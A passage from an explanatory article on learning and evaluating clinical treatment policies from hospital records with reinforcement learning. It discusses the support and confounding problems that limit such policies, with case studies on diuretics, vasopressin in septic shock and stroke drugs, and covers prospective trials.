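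New data narrow the range most when they come from the patients whose unknown outcomes make it wide. In the example, a study that gave the drug to 100 randomly chosen older patients would estimate their survival to within about 8.5 percentage points, and the policy's overall survival to within about 2.5. Such a study is ethical only if doctors are unsure whether the drug would help. Doctors could not ethically withhold a vasopressor from the sixty patients in the invented unit just to collect the missing data.

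### The objection that the ranges are too wide

For a single decision with a small gap, these ranges are often narrow enough to act on, as the example with a 10% gap shows, though critics say they are often too wide. In simulations, Susmann and colleagues found that their ranges could be shorter than ordinary confidence intervals when some propensities were very small. An ordinary interval relies on a few patients with very large weights, whereas moving those patients to the unsupported group widens the range only in proportion to their share of the population.

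One policy can also be clearly better than another even when their ranges overlap. In the invented unit, suppose a policy gives the drug only in the evening, and only to patients whose pressure was normal in the morning and is low now. Its survival lies between 70.9% and 94.9%, almost the same range as for "never treat". But both policies leave patients with low pressure all day untreated, so that group's unknown survival affects both equally. The new policy is better by exactly one point, because it treats a tenth of all patients and raises their survival from 80% to 90%. Alif and colleagues compare only the ends of the ranges, so it may be possible to settle more comparisons from the records than their 6.6% suggests.

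The objection has more force for long series of decisions. When Alif and colleagues calculated ranges that also allowed strictly for sampling error, the ranges covered at least 94% of all possible values, too wide to settle any comparison. A developer can still narrow them by restricting the policy to treatments with good support, or by adding an assumption about the others. A single estimate also contains such an assumption, usually in a program's settings. Doctors can judge whether survival might fall by three points for each year of age, but they can't dispute the number of decision trees or the way a program clusters patients.

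## Learning one narrow decision: diuretics, vasopressin and stroke drugs

In the standard sepsis problem, a policy chooses among 25 dose combinations up to 18 times per patient, and hardly any patient's treatment matches such a policy throughout. Researchers can instead learn a policy that decides about one kind of drug at a few moments, for patients whom doctors already treat in different ways. This allows far fewer courses of treatment, so more patients should match each candidate policy.

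| Decision | Options each time | Number of decisions | Possible courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | 25 | 18 | about $10^{25}$ |
| Whether to give a diuretic today | 2 | 8 | 256 |
| Whether to add vasopressin this hour | 2, until it starts | 120 | 121 |
| Which drugs to give after a stroke | 6 | 2 | 36 |

However, having few options does not guarantee support. The evening decision in the invented unit had only two options, but the doctors made the same choice for all sixty patients whose pressure had been low all day.

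### Where doctors differ

Suppose half of a group of similar patients receive a drug. Every doctor might give it to half of them, guided by something missing from the records. Or half of the doctors might give it to 80% of these patients and the other half to 20%. The propensity is 0.5 either way, but the second situation is better for learning because a patient's treatment depends largely on which doctor was on duty, which probably has little to do with how ill the patient was.

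Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, developed a method for finding such disagreement. It predicts each decision from the patient's characteristics $X$, then looks for a kind of patient $S$ and a group of doctors $G$ whose decisions depart most from the prediction:

$$D(S,G) = E\bigl[(Y - E[Y \mid X])\,G \mid X \in S\bigr].$$

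Here $Y$ is 1 if the doctor gave the drug, and $G$ is 1 if that doctor belongs to the group. If half of the doctors give the drug to 80% of their patients and the other half give it to 20%, the measure is $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.15$. If every doctor gives it to half of their patients, the measure is zero. No doctor needs to have seen every kind of patient, as long as each kind could have been seen by more than one doctor.

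Lim and colleagues applied the method to first-line diabetes treatment by more than 400 doctors, who averaged fewer than nine patients each. They found patterns of disagreement that fitted existing clinical knowledge. With so few patients per doctor, some disagreement will appear by chance, so the method compares its result with results from randomly shuffling the doctors.

Disagreement among clinicians helps only if their choices change what happens to patients. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this for sepsis with hourly records of 33,779 patients. They trained 81 neural networks to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks received the patient's condition and the doses of fluids and vasopressors given over that period, some received only the condition, and some only the doses. Including the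 doses barely improved the predictions. Replacing a patient's real doses with another patient's, or with zero, also made little difference.

The team could predict the doses themselves only poorly, especially for fluids and for several hours ahead. Doctors' choices therefore varied among similar patients, so the dose could have added information, but Park and colleagues conclude that the choices did not vary enough to change outcomes measurably.

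This test can detect only large effects. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to a random half of patients and it reduced severity by 0.2 standard deviations, a worthwhile benefit. Knowing who received it would explain 1% of the variation in severity and reduce the typical prediction error by about 0.5%. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a better model might have used the doses more effectively, or that filling in missing measurements might have made patients look more alike than they were. Still, if the effect of an ordinary dose change is this hard to detect among 33,779 patients, a search over 25 dose combinations is likely to pick up noise. Park and colleagues suggest limiting the training data to the most important decision points.

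### A daily decision about diuretics

Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Doctors give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, but they differ on when to start and stop. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 36,570 stays at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, from 2015 to 2019. The patients were adults who arrived through the emergency department and needed oxygen in the first 24 hours. The researchers learned a policy from the stays up to 2018 and tested it on the 6,805 stays of 2019. The policy decides once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic.

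The method, PROP-RL, sorts patient-days into 60 states. Like BCQ, it excludes treatments that doctors were unlikely to give. It also penalises uncertain ones. It then compares the estimated outcomes of giving and withholding the drug in each state. If they differ by less than a threshold, the policy leaves the decision to the doctors.

The policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states. In 22 others it recommended what most doctors had done. In the remaining two it always recommended the diuretic, which doctors had given only 34% and 35% of the time. Such a threshold cannot distinguish states where the drug makes no difference from states where confounding hides a difference, but doctors continue as before in both.

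Deferring also makes the policy much easier to evaluate. Where the policy copies the doctors' probabilities, the ratio in the importance weight is 1, so no patient drops out at that step. If doctors make the policy's choice with probability 0.8 at each of eight decisions, only 17% of patients match the policy throughout. If the policy defers at five of those decisions, 51% match at the other three. In the 2019 records, the effective sample size was 3,168, or 47% of the stays. By comparison, Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy matched 0.6% of their test patients.

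Lee, Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table compares the worst result for each version with an estimated mortality of 6.2% under the doctors' decisions.

| Deferral | Random splits of the development data | State definitions tried | Estimated mortality | Resampled test sets in which the policy beat the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | several | several | 5.7% | 97% |
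| yes | several | one | 6.0% | 71% |
| yes | one | several | 6.2% | 45% |
| yes | one | one | 7.5% | 20% |
| no | any | any | no usable policy | |

Without deferral, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, the team's minimum for trusting an estimate. Limiting the question to one drug a day was therefore not enough for evaluation in this hospital; the policy also had to defer in most states.

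The estimated fall in mortality from 6.2% to 5.7% has a 95% interval from just below zero to 1.1 points. The result looks stronger for the 2,152 stays that passed through at least one of the two states where the policy overruled most doctors. Estimated mortality there fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points and an effective sample size of 550. That 1.6-point reduction is about 34 deaths, or 0.5 points among all 6,805 patients. The two states therefore seem to account for nearly all of the benefit, so the main question in the study is whether these patients should receive diuretics more often.

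These patients were about 69 years old on average, compared with 63 for all patients, and had more signs of impaired kidneys. Lee, Tang and colleagues think this may explain why doctors hesitated to give them the drug. They argue that high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, show that these patients had excess fluid and might still have benefited. But average BNP was well above the whole group's 397 in only one of the two states, at 540. In the other it was 406. If doctors withheld the drug from patients whose kidneys were failing in ways the records missed, those who received it would have survived more often even if it had no effect. The team chose the recorded variables with a specialist to limit this problem but acknowledges that some confounding may remain.

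### An hourly decision about vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first to raise their blood pressure. If that isn't enough, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, but no trial has established when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for this decision, known as OVISS, from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

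| In the 227 hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

In hours when the doctors' choice agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), after weighting for recorded differences between patients. About 41% of patients in the external hospitals died. If the factor applied to the whole stay, mortality would fall to about 36%, a remarkable gain from changing when a familiar drug is started. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website for intensive care doctors, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials do not refute the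 rule because they did not tailor the starting time to the patient.

The policy covers one narrow decision but differs greatly from practice. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, doctors started it in the recommended hour in only 338, or 14%. The decision recurs every hour, and even an ordinary choice like starting vasopressin is rare in any single hour. If doctors start the drug in 2% of eligible patients in a given hour, a patient who started in the recommended hour gets a weight of about 50. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights, and the Bottom Line notes that readers can't judge the resulting bias without knowing how many weights were capped. It adds that the learning method did not penalise choices that doctors had never made in a given state.

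The result also depends on details of the set-up. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. When later rewards counted for slightly less ($\gamma = 0.95$ instead of 0.99), the factor moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death, added one for every hour survived, and added points when measurements improved. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours therefore scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

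To judge confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value. This is the smallest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result completely. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1 it is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

Death was common enough here that the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Inverted so that it exceeds 1, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.11$, which gives an E-value of 1.46. The weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of 1.27. An unrecorded factor of ordinary strength could therefore explain the finding. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and both probably influence survival.

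The team ran two further checks using comparisons that should show no effect, and found none. In the first, they tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd rather than even hours. This check can expose some errors in the analysis, but it cannot detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both odd and even hours. In the second, they tested an arbitrary rule that always started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. That rule showed no benefit, but this is little evidence about a rule whose recommendations depend on the patient's condition.

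Shock severity is an obvious concern. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a comment by the Society of Critical Care Medicine, argues that outcomes depend more on severity, particularly rising lactate and norepinephrine needs, than on any time limit. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

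### Confounding with perfect support

Suppose a drug has no effect. Half of the patients are robust, and 90% of them survive. The other half are frail, and 70% of them survive. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but the records don't show which patients are frail. The doctors give the drug to 70% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones. Survival is 84% with the drug and 76% without it.

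Every patient in these records has a propensity of 0.5, so support could not be better. The 95% interval for the apparent eight-point benefit is about five points either way with 1,000 patients and half a point with 100,000, so an analyst with the larger dataset would be confident of a benefit that doesn't exist. Neither pessimism nor restricting the policy to common treatments would correct this error.

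Rhee's study of Korean stroke patients shows both problems in real records. From a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals, Rhee kept the 44,894 patients with complete records who arrived after a new guideline took effect in April 2018. The study excluded earlier patients because a policy learned from them agreed with later treatment only 65% of the time. The policy learned from the remaining patients chooses among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a cholesterol-lowering statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

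The stroke-drug problem has 36 possible courses, the fewest in the table, yet its support was by far the worst. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21%, compared with 47% for the diuretic policy. Rhee attributes this to options that doctors rarely use, such as an anticoagulant without a statin, which 2.5% of patients received. That share alone cannot explain so small an effective sample size. If every patient had a 2.5% chance of receiving the option at both decisions, the largest weight would be 1,600. The largest in the study was about $10^{15}$, which corresponds to propensities of about three in 100 million at each decision.

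Such extreme propensities arise when doctors agree on treatment. Over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form, received an anticoagulant, and guidelines had already settled much of what the policy was meant to learn.

Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee first used the same reward to train policies with five families of algorithms: CQL, BCQ, IQL, imitation of the doctors, and a network that predicts the next treatment from the record so far. None gave evidence of an improvement. Rhee then tried 14 rewards in all, using CQL for the main comparisons. The standard reward was based on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. With this reward, the policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048).

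To test whether severity on arrival explained this gain, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 characteristics that did not include treatment. The adjusted reward counted only the difference between the actual and the predicted disability.

| Outcome behind the reward | Gain over doctors, unadjusted | Gain over doctors, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
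| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

In principle, the adjustment should not change the learned policy's gain over the doctors' policy. A patient's predicted disability depends only on their condition on arrival, so subtracting it lowers the value of both policies by the same amount. The gain shrank, which suggests that the evaluation model had not fully separated severity from treatment, although each reward also produced a somewhat different policy. The fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is within the uncertainty of the two estimates, but the one-year result, where the whole gain disappeared, is more convincing.

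All of these gains are tiny. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so the largest three-month gain is about 6% of a point. Rhee nonetheless calculated an E-value of 18.37 for it, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong confounder could explain the result. Rhee explains that E-values concern confounders missing from the records, whereas here the bias came in through the reward. The calculation is also weak because Rhee converted the gain to a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, so a trivial gain gets a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

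A second analysis, without reinforcement learning, fitted separate outcome models for patients with different treatments and compared their predictions. After the adjustment for severity, the estimated treatment effect shrank by 75% among all patients and by 90% among the 9,900 patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, for whom the records offered the best comparisons. The original estimate was therefore unreliable even for patients with good comparison data. The adjustment may also have removed some of the real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is far too little to explain reductions of this size.

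Doctors prescribe anticoagulants to patients with atrial fibrillation to prevent strokes. Yet in a direct comparison of later strokes of any kind, the rate was one percentage point higher among patients who received them than among those who did not. Rhee attributes this to the treated patients having had more severe strokes to begin with, and to a comparison group of only 527. Doctors can recognize this error from what they already know about anticoagulants, but they have no such check for a question that no trial has answered, such as when to start vasopressin.

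### What prospective testing would add

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sorts the evidence for a learned policy into six steps. Researchers first justify the decision, states and reward with clinicians, then check whether the records can support the comparison. They estimate the policy's value, test how it holds up under plausible changes, study it prospectively, and keep monitoring it after adoption. Zhao wants researchers to check coverage and confounding before they search for the best policy, and warns that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment in a rare state.

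OVISS has been tested more thoroughly than the policies in the other two studies, since its developers tried it in other hospitals and varied its assumptions. But Zhao also argues that the further a policy departs from current practice, the more of it remains untested, and OVISS would raise the use of vasopressin from 31% to 87% of patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before any use at the bedside. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, they plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

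Prospective testing can start with a silent deployment, in which the program makes recommendations that no doctor sees. This would show whether the measurements arrive in time and how often the recommendations differ from doctors' current decisions. Because nobody's treatment changes, it would not show whether following the rule saves lives. Only a randomised trial removes the influence of unrecorded differences between patients, because it assigns patients at random to be treated by the rule or not.

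Testing one narrow decision keeps such a trial feasible. If the estimate for the two diuretic states is right, a trial would need roughly 1,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 3.8% to 2.2%. If the true benefit is half as large, it would need about 8,000 per group. Detecting the apparent effect of vasopressin would take about 1,500 per group, and probably more, because ordinary care already matches the rule some of the time. The stroke policy's adjusted gain is only about 0.015 points on the disability scale, so a trial of the whole policy would need around 200,000 patients per group and would not be worth running.

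A trial can also measure what doctors do with the advice, which no analysis of old records can. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling. Overall, the model scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors. Where the plausible treatments for a patient differed widely, it scored 1.43 points lower, although the interval for that difference included zero. This result complicates the strategy of studying decisions on which doctors disagree, because disagreement provides comparisons but may also mark the patients whose best treatment depends on information the model lacks.

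The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of up to six such difficult cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the model's advice. The table shows how often the physicians chose a top-rated treatment.

| Advice from the model | Physicians' choices rated best | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
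| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better choices than the one recommended. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. No form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice, and expert ratings of written cases are only a substitute for patients' survival. Even so, an off-policy estimate assumes that doctors follow the policy exactly, and these physicians did not.

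Randomised tests are easier where a bad recommendation does little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a program that encourages physical activity. Zhao describes a related design, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same person repeatedly, for instance each time the program could send a message. Every option then has a known probability above zero at every decision, so positivity holds by design.

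If a hospital adopts a policy of giving diuretics to every patient in the two disputed states, its new records will contain no patients in those states who did not receive them. The hospital could then no longer tell from its own data whether the policy still helps, for example after a new drug arrives or the patients change. Continuing to randomise a small share of these decisions while doctors remain unsure which choice is better would keep the comparison possible.
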